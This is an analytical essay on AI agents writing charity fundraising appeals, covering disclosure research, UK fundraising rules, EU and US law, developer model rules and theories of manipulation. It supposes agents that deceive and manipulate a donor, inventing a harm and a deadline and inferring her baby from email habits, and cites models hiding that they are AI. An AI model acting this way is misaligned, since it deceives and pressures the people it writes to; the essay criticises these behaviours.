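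A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it had to argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim. That cut the effect to 6.3 points. People in this group thought the conversation more manipulative, considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, but they didn't become significantly angrier. They saw all of this information together, so the order to hide the aim may have caused much of the drop. A charity that admits from the start that it is asking for money has less to reveal, so disclosure might weaken its appeal less.

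One likely reason an AI label hurts a charity appeal but not a policy argument is that the quality of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it, while people value expressions of care less if nobody cares. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply from an AI, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Those who suspected that their supposedly human correspondent had used AI felt less supported.

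In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated replies that showed understanding almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI, but they preferred the human label when a reply shared their feelings or expressed concern for them. Many were willing to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately, and some chose to have a human read their story even if they would get no answer.

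Other research is more favorable to AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that people tend to rate AI's sympathetic replies above human ones, although labeling the replies as AI-written reduces this advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt equally heard by an AI and a human when both were accurately labeled.

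These people were looking for comfort, and nobody asked them for money. Still, the results suggest that Ruth's agent should avoid sentences like "I was so sorry to hear about your hours", which she may find hollow. "If money is tight, you can pause or give less" is useful whoever wrote it. The results are also compatible with Talhelm's, because a reader can feel sorry for a sick girl without believing that the software telling her story feels anything.

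### What disclosure can repair

Disclosure corrects a donor's mistake about who is writing to her, and charities can't rely on donors to find out by asking. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute showed 784 people from 49 countries conversations in which the other party might be an AI, and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies contained a direct question. When the researchers put such questions to 17 text models, the rate at which the models disclosed being AI ranged from 8% to 92%. A single instruction to conceal it lowered even the best performers' rates below 30%. A donor who asks may therefore get a false answer, which is one reason for the legal duties to disclose.

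Once donors know they are dealing with an AI, a truthful explanation of why the charity uses one can reduce their suspicion of the charity's motives. The explanation can't provide the human contact that many of them want, or persuade people who object to AI on principle.

An AI label also doesn't protect donors much against a bad argument. If message C began with "I am an AI", Ruth would know that an AI wrote it, but she would still need to be told that the charity can't trace the effect of her gifts in order to judge the accusation.

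Message D would need an even fuller disclosure. The agent would have to tell Ruth how it had guessed that she had a baby, and that it had made up the midnight deadline. She seems unlikely to give £10 after reading that.

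## What do fundraising codes, laws and AI developers' rules allow?

Messages C and D would both break the UK's fundraising code, because each tells Ruth something that the charity either made up or can't know. The rules on guilt are less clear. A charity isn't allowed to try to make Ruth feel guilty on her doorstep, but it might be allowed to do so by email if it tells the truth. AI laws in Europe and the United States would rarely prevent such an email.

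### What the UK code requires

The current edition of the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers fundraising for charitable purposes, but not for a personal cause such as a pet's operation. The code isn't legally binding, but when a charity breaks it, the Regulator usually publishes its findings and may ask the charity to remove the Regulator's badge from its materials.

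These are the rules that matter most for Ruth:

| Subject | Rule | What the charity must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | 1.1.2 | Take all reasonable steps to fundraise well, including "not putting undue pressure on a person to donate" |
| Privacy | 1.1.2 | The same, including "not unreasonably intruding on a person's privacy" |
| Persistence | 1.1.2 | The same, including "not using unreasonably persistent approaches" |
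| Requests to stop | 1.1.2, 8.4.1 | Accept "a request to end an interaction", and send no appeals to people who have indicated they don't want them |
| Misleading claims | 1.2.1 | Not mislead donors, whether by "leaving out information", by being inaccurate or unclear, or by "exaggerating details" |
| Evidence | 1.2.3 | Have "appropriate evidence" for any claim that people are likely to take literally, including an implied one |
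| Vulnerable people | 5.2.2 | Not take advantage of a donor's trust, lack of knowledge, apparent need for care or "vulnerable circumstances" |
| Ability to decide | 5.2.3 | Refuse a gift from anyone it has reason to believe can't make an informed decision, and return one if it finds out later |

The rules on truth are the firmest, because a charity either has evidence for a claim or it doesn't. One example in the code is close to Ruth's case. A charity must not claim that a gift will help a particular child if it may spend the money on something else.

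The rules on pressure are much looser. The code's glossary doesn't define "undue pressure", and the code uses words like "unreasonably", so charities judge for themselves what is acceptable until somebody complains. The Fundraising Regulator deliberately replaced detailed rules with broad principles, partly so that the code could cover new kinds of fundraising. The redrafted code had about 70% fewer rules. Some consultation respondents worried that this would make the code uncertain or subjective, so the Regulator added examples and guidance.

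Under the code, a fundraiser may ask for money no more than three times during a phone call. The code sets no numerical limit for emails, but the charity must be able to justify how often it sends them and must avoid "bombarding people". An agent that sends Ruth a fourth message in a fortnight may or may not have broken that rule.

Ruth cancelled her direct debit but didn't tell the charity to leave her alone, so the cancellation doesn't clearly count as a request to stop. If she answers the agent with "please don't write again", the agent must end the conversation and the charity must stop its appeals. The charity also needed a legal basis for emailing her. UK law generally requires consent for fundraising emails, although a recent change, the charitable purposes soft opt-in, relaxes this for some supporters. The Fundraising Regulator published a guide to the change in June 2026.

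### Guilt at the door and guilt by email

Two of the code's rules mention guilt. Under rule 7.1.1, people collecting money must not act in a way that is "dishonest or manipulative, or tries to make potential donors feel guilty", but the rule is in a section on collections in the street, at the door and on private sites. Under rule 8.1.6, items that a charity encloses with a letter, such as a free gift, must not encourage people to give out of "guilt or embarrassment".

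Neither rule covers the wording of an email. Suppose the agent emailed Ruth the truthful guilt appeal suggested earlier: "Your £10 paid for twenty breakfasts a month, and since you stopped we have had to find that money elsewhere." A fundraiser who said this at her door to make her feel guilty would break rule 7.1.1. The email would break the code only if the Regulator considered it undue pressure or found that it breached another general duty, such as the duty to be respectful.

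The Regulator could reasonably decide either way. It says that its lists of examples are incomplete and that the principles are meant to apply widely, so it might use the doorstep rule to judge what counts as undue pressure anywhere. But it could have put a ban on guilt in the part of the code that applies to all fundraising, and it didn't. Being stricter at the door also makes practical sense, because DellaVigna and colleagues found that refusing there is unpleasant, whereas Ruth can delete an email.

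The Chartered Institute of Fundraising, the professional body for British fundraisers, quotes a stricter rule for television and radio in its guidance on undue pressure. A charity's broadcast advertisement may not imply that people who decline to give "lack proper feeling" or are neglecting a duty. This comes very close to banning guilt appeals, even truthful ones. The corresponding rule for other advertising, which can include email, is weaker. It forbids causing fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and any distress must not be excessive.

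The Institute also gives fundraisers questions to ask themselves. Are they making assumptions about the donor's finances or motives? Are they comparing her with other people? Are they talking about the good her gift could do, rather than what will happen if she doesn't give? Would they be comfortable if someone they care about were treated this way? Message A fits these questions better than message C, even if every word of message C were true. The questions are advice, so a charity that ignores them hasn't necessarily broken a rule. The Institute accepts emotive language where a charity can justify it. It also warns that pressure on fundraisers to meet targets can turn into pressure on donors.

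Part of the guidance is out of date. It quotes an older version of the code, which said that "reasonable persuasion is allowed" before forbidding undue pressure. The 2025 rule on undue pressure omits those words. Persuasion is still legal, but a charity can no longer cite the old wording to defend a forceful appeal.

### Who answers for what the agent writes

The code's main duties fall on the charity, so it makes little difference that the code defines a fundraiser as a person who asks for money, which might seem to leave out software. Under the Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, published in December 2025, charities are responsible for anything that AI wholly or partly generates for their fundraising. Ruth's charity therefore can't excuse message C by saying that the agent chose the words.

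The guidance asks charities to have a human check AI-generated content for accuracy, fairness and legality before they use it. Where no human is immediately involved, as with a chatbot or voicebot, it asks them to monitor and audit what the system does. An agent that writes its own emails doesn't fit clearly into either case. Staff could approve the first email to Ruth before it was sent, but a reply in a live conversation could not wait for approval. A British charity that stopped approving its agent's emails in advance, as the Illinois Institute of Technology did, would have trouble showing that it had followed the guidance.

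The more likely donors are to be misled, the more open charities should be about their use of AI. The Fundraising Regulator says a policy on the charity's website is sometimes enough, but that in other cases the donor needs to know about a particular use of AI. This doesn't require every agent to introduce itself as an AI. But a charity would find it hard to defend an agent that signs its emails "Sarah" and discusses a donor's family if the only notice was on a web page the donor had never visited.

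The Regulator doesn't regulate the companies that sell agents. In September 2026 its policy director, Paul Winyard, strongly encouraged AI advisers and suppliers to include its guidance in what they tell charities, but the Regulator announced no way of making them comply (UK Fundraising, *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too*). A vendor might have legal duties if it counts as a professional fundraiser, which in English law includes anyone carrying on a fundraising business. It would then need a written agreement with the charity and would have to tell donors how it is paid. It isn't obvious whether renting out an agent is a fundraising business or just a software business.

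### What Olive Cooke's case changed

The case of one donor, Olive Cooke, did much to shape the British rules on pressure. Cooke, who was 92 and lived in Bristol, had sold poppies for the Royal British Legion for 76 years when she died in May 2015. Newspapers reported claims that charities had hounded her. The coroner concluded that she had taken her own life and said she had suffered from depression for years, according to The Independent's *Olive Cooke inquest*. Her family did not believe that charities were responsible for her death, but said the number of requests, especially by post, had upset her.

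The Fundraising Standards Board, which then handled complaints about fundraising, asked its members what contact they had had with Olive Cooke. Its *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke’s case* (2016) found that 99 charities held her details and that she had given to 88 of them. Their mailings to her rose from 119 in 2000 to 466 in 2014. That was probably only about a sixth of the charity mail she received, since she had told a local newspaper that she got 267 charity mailings in a single month.

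Few of these charities wrote very often. On average each sent her just under six mailings a year, some of them probably newsletters. The trouble came from the number of charities and how they had found her. Seventy of the 99 had obtained her details from someone else, such as another charity or a company that sold lists. Twenty-four had passed her details on. Most of the 24 said they had her permission, but in nearly every case they had assumed it because she had not objected. Only 14 of the 99 always gave her a box to tick if she wanted the letters to stop.

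The investigation covered volume, data and consent, not whether the letters tried to make her feel guilty, so it isn't evidence that guilt appeals harmed her. It does show that a person can feel under heavy pressure even when no single charity has done anything that looks extreme. Similarly, of 384 complaints received in three weeks following the news coverage, 42% were about how often charities made contact, while 7% came from people who felt pressured on the phone.

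The changes required charities to offer a clear way to opt out and barred them from selling supporters' details. They also added a ban on undue pressure to the code and removed the phrase "reasonable persuasion", which later returned and stayed until the 2025 edition. Parliament acted too. Decision Marketing's *Charities cleared over Olive’s suicide* describes a clause that campaigners called Olive's Law, which required charities to sign agreements to prevent aggressive fundraising. In England and Wales, a charity's contract with a professional fundraiser must now explain how the fundraiser will protect people from unreasonable intrusion, persistence and undue pressure. Many charities must also report each year on what they have done to protect the public from these. The law doesn't define undue pressure either.

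The present Regulator took over in July 2016, following a review chaired by Sir Stuart Etherington, according to the Charity Commission's *Regulators join forces to remind the public of their responsibilities when fundraising*. The Regulator runs the Fundraising Preference Service, which lets people tell specific charities to stop contacting them. Someone in Mrs Cooke's position still has to name each charity, so the service helps less when a hundred agents each write a few times a year.

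### Duties to donors and duties to beneficiaries

Other codes are more general. The Association of Fundraising Professionals, a membership body based in the United States, amended its code in December 2023, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the *AFP Code of Ethical Standards* (2023). The association calls it the only enforceable code of ethics in the profession. It applies to members, including businesses, and to anyone who holds the association's certifications. An AI agent can't be a member, but the fundraiser who runs it and the company that sells it can.

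The association has long barred members from taking a percentage of the gifts they bring in, for fear that they will put their own income before the donor and the cause. A charity that trains or selects an agent by how much it raises recreates much of the incentive the association wanted to remove, even though the agent has no income to protect.

The International Statement on Ethical Principles in Fundraising sets out five principles: honesty, respect, integrity, transparency and responsibility. Associations from countries including the United States, Canada, Brazil and France approved its current version in July 2018, according to UK Fundraising (2018). It doesn't replace national codes, so the UK code still sets the detailed rules in Britain. The previous version, the *International Statement of Ethical Principles in Fundraising* (2017), asked fundraisers to respect the dignity of both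 donors and beneficiaries, and not to mislead either. Message C breaks the honesty principle. The "respect" principle is too broad to settle whether a truthful guilt appeal is acceptable, particularly if what seems respectful to the donor leaves the beneficiary with less.

Rogare, a fundraising think tank, has built a theory around that conflict. In *Fundraising Ethics: A Rights-Balancing Approach* (2019), its director, Ian MacQuillin, and Adrian Sargeant argue that fundraisers have a duty to ask for support on behalf of beneficiaries, as well as duties to respect donors' rights. In their view, fundraising is ethical when it balances the two so that donors and beneficiaries both benefit and neither group suffers significant harm.

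The best argument for this view is that the people in need have no part in the conversation between Ruth and the agent. Ruth can complain, unsubscribe or take her money elsewhere, but a hungry seven-year-old can do none of this. If the charity counts only Ruth's comfort, it may give up a truthful appeal that would have fed him to spare her a moment's unease. Donors have a right not to be deceived and a right to refuse, but it is much harder to show that they have a right never to feel uncomfortable about other people's need.

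On the donor-centred view, fundraisers should put the donor's wishes and experience first. The weaker version is a business strategy, which holds that happy donors stay longer and give more. The stronger version calls for a firm rule in favour of donors, because a charity is not an impartial judge between a donor and its own cause. The money is Ruth's, and the charity wants it for a cause it considers urgent. If the charity may weigh her discomfort against a child's hunger, it will nearly always decide that hunger matters more, and other charities will do the same. Each of the 99 charities on Mrs Cooke's list could have argued that one more letter did more good than harm.

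Both views rule out messages C and D, since lying to Ruth violates her rights however much money it raises. They differ on the truthful guilt appeal. A rights-balancer could allow it if it raised more for the breakfast clubs and did Ruth no real harm. But that defence needs evidence that adding guilt to plain facts raises more money, and so far there is very little. If a charity can raise as much with message A, it can't justify the guilt appeal by its benefit to the beneficiaries.

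An AI agent also makes the donor-centred worry more serious, because it can repeat the same biased judgement thousands of times a day. A Rogare project team concluded in February 2024 that AI lacked the knowledge of fundraising ethics to make ethical decisions and needed human oversight, according to UK Fundraising's *Using AI in fundraising requires ethical & data upskilling, Rogare report cautions*. The team's leader, Cherian Koshy, also doubted whether enough fundraisers had the skills to oversee it. Models have improved a great deal since then and may well be able to explain both theories, but that doesn't remove the bias if the charity rewards the agent only for gifts.

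The UK code combines the two approaches. It requires fundraisers to be truthful, however needy the beneficiary. Its rules on pressure use the words "undue" and "unreasonably", which leave room for the kind of weighing that Rogare recommends. The Fundraising Standards Board described the reforms after Mrs Cooke's death as a rebalancing between a charity's "right to ask" and the public's "right to say no".

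### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has no general exemption for charities. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned some forms of manipulation by AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required AI systems to disclose that they are AI.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) is narrower than it first appears. It applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
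2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to that person, to someone else or to a group.

Message D might meet the first three conditions. Its deadline is invented, and Ruth could restart her gift because of it. But losing £10 a month to a gift she can cancel at any time is unlikely to count as significant harm, even for someone whose hours have been cut. The answer could change if an agent talked a confused widower out of his savings. It might also change if an agent took small sums from very many people, since the article covers harm to groups.

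An appeal to guilt would not by itself trigger the ban. In its guidelines on the prohibited practices, the European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A truthful guilt appeal from an agent that openly asks for money probably counts as lawful persuasion.

Article 50 gives ordinary donors more protection. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider will usually be the vendor, but a charity that built its own agent would take on the duty itself.

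Ruth lives in England, so the Act wouldn't normally protect her. If the same agent wrote to a donor in Dublin, the Act would entitle that donor to know that an AI was asking, but not why the agent mentioned her baby.

### American rules on voices and bots

American law depends much more on how the agent makes contact. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against nuisance calls. Callers, including charities, therefore generally need a person's consent before using an AI voice to call her mobile phone. But charities may make up to three such calls to a home landline in 30 days without prior consent, if they let people opt out.

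These rules, like the British ban on automated calls, developed around recorded messages. The UK code describes an automated call as one in which a dialling system "plays a recorded message", which doesn't fit an AI that listens and answers. The American ruling does cover AI voices. But it restricts only the calling, not the arguments made on the call, so an agent with the donor's consent may use any guilt appeal that the general law on fraud and deception allows.

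The best-known law on written messages from bots is California's, passed in 2018. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The law would seem to cover an undisclosed bot that campaigned on a ballot measure, but not one that asked a Californian for a donation, because a gift is neither a purchase nor a vote. Maine passed a broader law in 2025 that covers chatbots that could mislead consumers in "trade and commerce", but it isn't clear that asking for a gift is commerce.

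Genuine non-profits are also generally exempt from the authority of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal agency that polices deceptive business practices, although its telemarketing rules bind companies that charities hire to make calls. State officials can act against charities that lie to donors. If Ruth lived in the United States, she would therefore have some protection against message C, because it makes a false claim, but often no clear right to know that a machine wrote it.

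### What developers tell their models

An agent is also subject to the rules of the company that made its underlying model. These rules shape how the model behaves in training and use, but Ruth can't enforce them, and a model doesn't always follow them.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, permits emotional appeals only if they are "accurate and relevant" and do not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. Claude should ask itself whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone. Whatever the business deploying it instructs, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through "false urgency", or deceive them into thinking they are talking to a human.

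This comes closer than any of the laws to a rule about guilt. It allows an agent to arouse guilt only if the guilt fits the facts. Message C fails because the harm it describes may never have happened. The truthful version could pass if Ruth's cancelled gift did leave a gap. How the rule applies to Ruth is still arguable, because she is clearly a user once she is chatting with the agent but less clearly one when its first email reaches her, and giving £10 to a charity she likes may not be against her interests.

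OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 edition barred a model from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", and counted psychological manipulation as a kind of steering. An agent that raises money or speaks for a cause mostly pursues someone else's agenda, so this rule fits it badly. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The first, "faithfulness to human intent", is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

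These values could conflict for Ruth's agent. Faithfulness gives weight to the charity's wish for her £10. Honesty rules out the false claims in messages C and D, and concern for human agency counts against hurrying her. But a list of values can't by itself determine how much guilt a charity may ask a model to arouse with true statements.

### The four messages under the rules

Message A is allowed if the charity can lawfully email Ruth and has evidence that a breakfast costs 50p. If part of each gift pays for other things, the charity should say so, because Ruth will take "£10 a month still buys twenty" literally.

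Message B needs small corrections. The charity has changed the boy's name, and rule 8.1.4 requires it to make any such change clear. If people could identify him from the story, the charity also needs informed permission. The message asks for money to run the club at Callum's school, but the charity pools its donations. Unless it will spend Ruth's gift on that club, it should say that the money will support its breakfast clubs in general. With those changes, the code doesn't forbid the story for being sad.

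The rules on evidence and misleading claims bar Message C, whether or not it puts undue pressure on Ruth. "Because you stopped, a child went without" is a literal claim about a real event, and the charity has no evidence for it.

Message D is barred too, because the agent invented both the list and the midnight deadline. Without them, it would be less clear whether the message is barred. "Now that you have a little one of your own" uses something Ruth never told the charity. That looks like an unreasonable intrusion on her privacy, but the Regulator would have to decide. Under the code, people are in vulnerable circumstances when they are especially susceptible to harm, which can change from day to day. A mother who is awake at four in the morning may or may not be in such circumstances, but the way the agent guessed about the baby gives it reason to consider that she might be.

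The rules are least clear about truthful guilt appeals. A British charity could not broadcast such an appeal if it implied that Ruth had failed in a responsibility, and its collectors could not use one at her door to make her feel guilty. The charity could send the appeal by email and wait to see whether anyone complained.

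## When is an appeal to guilt manipulation?

If Ruth was wrong to stop giving, making her feel guilty may simply be telling her the truth. Some philosophers think that most people in rich countries do wrong by giving so little, and if they are right, a charity can appeal to guilt honestly. It can also use guilt to manipulate people, which means influencing them in a way that wrongly bypasses or corrupts their judgement. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Messages C and D are manipulation on nearly all their accounts, but the accounts differ on whether a true appeal to guilt is. Several also depend on what the sender intends, which makes them hard to apply when the sender is an AI agent.

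### Does Ruth owe the charity anything?

In November 1971, some nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that people in rich countries could not justify giving so little. His main principle was that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Under a weaker version, which he thought was enough for his conclusion, they ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter next to a child's life.

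Almost everyone agrees that a bystander should save the child drowning in the pond. But Singer's principle applies however far away the person in need is, and however many others could help. A refugee thousands of miles away counts as much as a neighbour's child, and a bystander at the pond isn't excused because other people are doing nothing, although Singer grants that he may feel less guilty. The principle also implies that it is wrong to buy new clothes to look smart when the money could keep another person from starving. People don't usually feel guilty about this, and Singer thinks they are mistaken about what they owe.

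If he is right, guilt about not giving is often warranted, and an appeal that arouses it could correct a moral mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, lists guilt trips among ten tactics that people call manipulative. But it allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if she prefers to do something seriously immoral.

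Many people reply to Singer that giving to famine relief is good, but that keeping the money isn't wrong. Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson worried that people will ignore a moral code altogether if it asks too much of them. Singer answers that this is a question of fact, that people's sense of what is reasonable depends on what those around them do, and that ending widespread starvation is worth the risk. He adds that the worry concerns only what we should require of others, not what each of us ought to do. That distinction matters to a fundraiser because a guilt appeal is a way of requiring something of someone else. Even if Singer is right about Ruth's duty, the charity still has to ask whether accusing her does any good, and the experiments on blame suggest that it usually does very little.

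Another reply is that each person owes only a fair share. If everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer points out that not everyone will give £5, so a person who gives more will prevent more suffering. He seems right about what her money can do. It is harder to settle whether other people's failure to give can increase what she owes, and someone who has given her share while her neighbours gave nothing has some reason to resent a message that accuses her.

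Singer's essay helped to inspire the effective giving movement, according to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Some people in that movement prefer to describe giving as an opportunity. They think a person with a modest income should be excited that she can do as much good as the rescuer at the pond. On this view, someone who doesn't give has missed a chance to do something worthwhile, and regret fits her situation better than guilt. But nobody would say that a man who walked past the drowning child had just missed an opportunity. If giving is a duty, calling it an opportunity understates it. Message A avoids the dispute by telling Ruth what £10 does and leaving her to decide whether she has a duty to give it.

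Singer's argument gives the charity little support for accusing Ruth in particular. His weaker principle required her to keep giving only if she could do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, and £10 a month may be significant to a new mother whose employer has cut her hours. She has also given £360 over three years, which may well be a fair share. The argument doesn't favour this charity either, since it could just as easily lead her to send the £10 somewhere it might prevent a death, and for all the agent knows, she has done so. An agent could honestly tell its whole mailing list that most people could give more than they do, but it doesn't know enough to tell Ruth that she did wrong by cancelling.

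### Guilt of the right kind in the wrong amount

Suppose Ruth could have afforded £5 a month after her working hours fell, but she cancelled the whole gift because changing the amount was a nuisance. A little guilt would then be appropriate. Guilt is the right kind of feeling when someone really has fallen short, and the right amount when it roughly matches how far they fell short. If a message leaves Ruth feeling that she abandoned a hungry child, guilt is still the right kind of feeling, but she feels too much of it.

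Nobody has a scale for how much guilt a situation warrants. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) admits that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for shame or only regret, and he doubts that there is an objective standard. Still, some excessive appeals to guilt are easy to identify because they exaggerate what one person could have changed.

In an invented case, a charity writes to Ruth, "Last month 300 children on our waiting list had no breakfast. Last month you cancelled your gift." Both sentences are true. But feeding 300 children for 20 school days takes 6,000 breakfasts, which cost £3,000, and Ruth's £10 would have bought 20. By putting the two facts side by side, the charity invites her to feel responsible for 300 times as many missed breakfasts as her gift could have prevented.

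This doesn't depend on the excuse that Singer rejects. The bystander at the pond could save the child by himself, whatever the others did, but Ruth's £10 could never have bought more than twenty breakfasts, whether or not anyone else gave. Her gift may have had even less effect than that, since the charity pools donations and may have covered the gap from its reserves.

A message can also mislead by what it leaves out. Noggle counts deliberately withholding relevant facts as manipulation, and one of his examples is a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on overheads and fundraisers' salaries. The agent has Ruth's cancellation and the 720 breakfasts she paid for in the same record. If it reminded her only of the cancellation, it would be asking her to judge herself on one decision out of three years.

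### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. The first definition is hard to apply literally to guilt appeals, because a person who reads one, thinks about it and then decides is reasoning throughout. And if every appeal to feeling bypassed reason, a graphic warning about texting while driving would be manipulation too, which few people believe.

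Noggle's 1996 account is a form of the trickery view. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance. On his account, someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's levers away from the settings that the *influencer* thinks are ideal for her.

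Noggle gives an example that is close to fundraising. If you vividly describe starving children in Rwanda to make me sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight, you haven't manipulated me, even though you appealed to my feelings. Message B isn't manipulation either, once it has the small corrections that the UK code requires. Message C is manipulation if the sender doesn't believe its claim about the child. Message D contains two lies, about the list and the deadline, and it resembles another of Noggle's cases, in which Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack brings up possible lay-offs at Jill's work, which have little bearing on the decision, so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Ruth's baby likewise has little bearing on how many breakfasts £10 buys.

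Noggle uses the influencer's own standards because he wants manipulation to work like lying. Someone who believes a falsehood isn't lying when he repeats it, and someone who sincerely thinks Ruth should feel terrible isn't manipulating her when he tries to make her feel that way. He may still be cruel or badly wrong. Noggle says a racist who stirs up racial fear because he thinks it is justified may be worse than someone who only pretends to think so.

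A case from Anne Barnhill, quoted in Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*, makes this hard to accept for guilt. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel that way. She cancels the trip. Mike is sincere, but Barnhill considers this a manipulative guilt trip, and most people would probably agree. In 2014, she defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's interest. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose ideals count. If the correct ideals count, whatever the influencer believes, then an activist who honestly believes Ruth should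 be miserable over £10 also manipulates her.

The condition about self-interest does little to distinguish manipulative fundraising appeals from other ones, since nearly every gift leaves the giver with less money. An appeal is manipulative if the charity gets the gift by distorting what the giver believes or feels.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Message D fits this definition well, because Ruth doesn't know that the agent worked out from her email habits that she has a baby, and she can't easily find out that the deadline is false. Message C openly tries to make her feel guilty but hides the charity's lack of evidence. By this definition, a truthful guilt appeal isn't manipulation,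 however guilty it makes her feel, because it hides nothing.

Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the victim. If Ruth found out that the agent had invented the deadline, message D would not be manipulation, even though the agent had done the same thing. A government that took this view might also try to teach donors to spot tricks instead of stopping charities from using them. Klenk gives the example of Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and why, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

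Marcia Baron is more concerned with character. In *Manipulativeness*, she treats being manipulative as a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. The manipulative person goes too far in trying to influence others, or does it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. Someone at the other extreme won't even try to stop a drunk friend from driving home. A charity can also fail in that direction if it is so afraid of upsetting donors that it never tells them children are hungry. Baron also recognises forms of manipulation that work by pressure. Messages C and D both apply pressure, C by accusing Ruth and D by hurrying her.

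The remaining two accounts concern how the sender chooses what to say. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that a person can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. One of his examples is Green, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She knows she can't win on that issue, so she asks pollsters which policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that the policies were also the right ones. The voters chose well and for good reasons, but Green would have offered them bad reasons if those had worked better.

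Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows her what reasons she has to do it. Because the definition depends on the method, a parent who tricks a child into eating vegetables meets it, even if the parent knows they are good for him. Klenk doesn't think such manipulation is always wrong. As he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because the earlier word suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan carefully.

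The table applies these accounts to Ruth's messages. The last column covers the truthful guilt appeal, in which the charity reminds her that it has had to replace her £10.

| Account | Messages A and B | Message C | Message D | Truthful guilt appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noggle, 1996 | No, if the sender thinks the feelings fit | Yes, unless the sender believes the claim | Yes | No, if the sender thinks the guilt fits |
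| Barnhill | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it causes too much guilt |
| Susser and colleagues | No | Yes, because the lack of evidence is hidden | Yes | No |
| Baron | No | Probably | Yes | Only if it presses too hard |
| Gorin | Only if the sender cares about nothing but results | Yes | Yes | Only if the sender cares about nothing but results |
| Klenk | Only if the sender is indifferent to Ruth's reasons | Yes, if the sender didn't care whether it was true | Yes | Only if the sender is indifferent to Ruth's reasons |

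These verdicts involve some judgement, especially those based on Baron's account, which describes a trait and doesn't include a test for single messages. But a charity can reject messages C and D without a theory of manipulation.

### True appeals that an agent picks because they work

Suppose the agent tests forty emails on its lapsed donors and chooses message A because it raises the most money, without considering whether the message is true or helps anyone decide. Every word of the message Ruth receives is true and relevant, but it is still manipulative on Gorin's and Klenk's accounts, though not on the others.

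It seems odd to say that Ruth has been manipulated, since she learned what £10 buys and was free to ignore it. Gorin's examples may persuade us because Green, and the man in another case, conceal what they are really after. The man gives a friend two months of excellent advice so that she will believe a lie he plans to tell her. That reason doesn't apply to the charity, because Ruth knows that it wants her £10.

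Even so, Gorin and Klenk have identified a fault in the agent. If message D had earned more than message A, the agent would have sent message D. Ruth has no complaint about the email she received, but the charity has an urgent reason to change how the agent chooses, because the agent is honest only when an honest email raises the most money. For a company that sends millions of messages, this fault matters more than whether any one message counts as manipulation.

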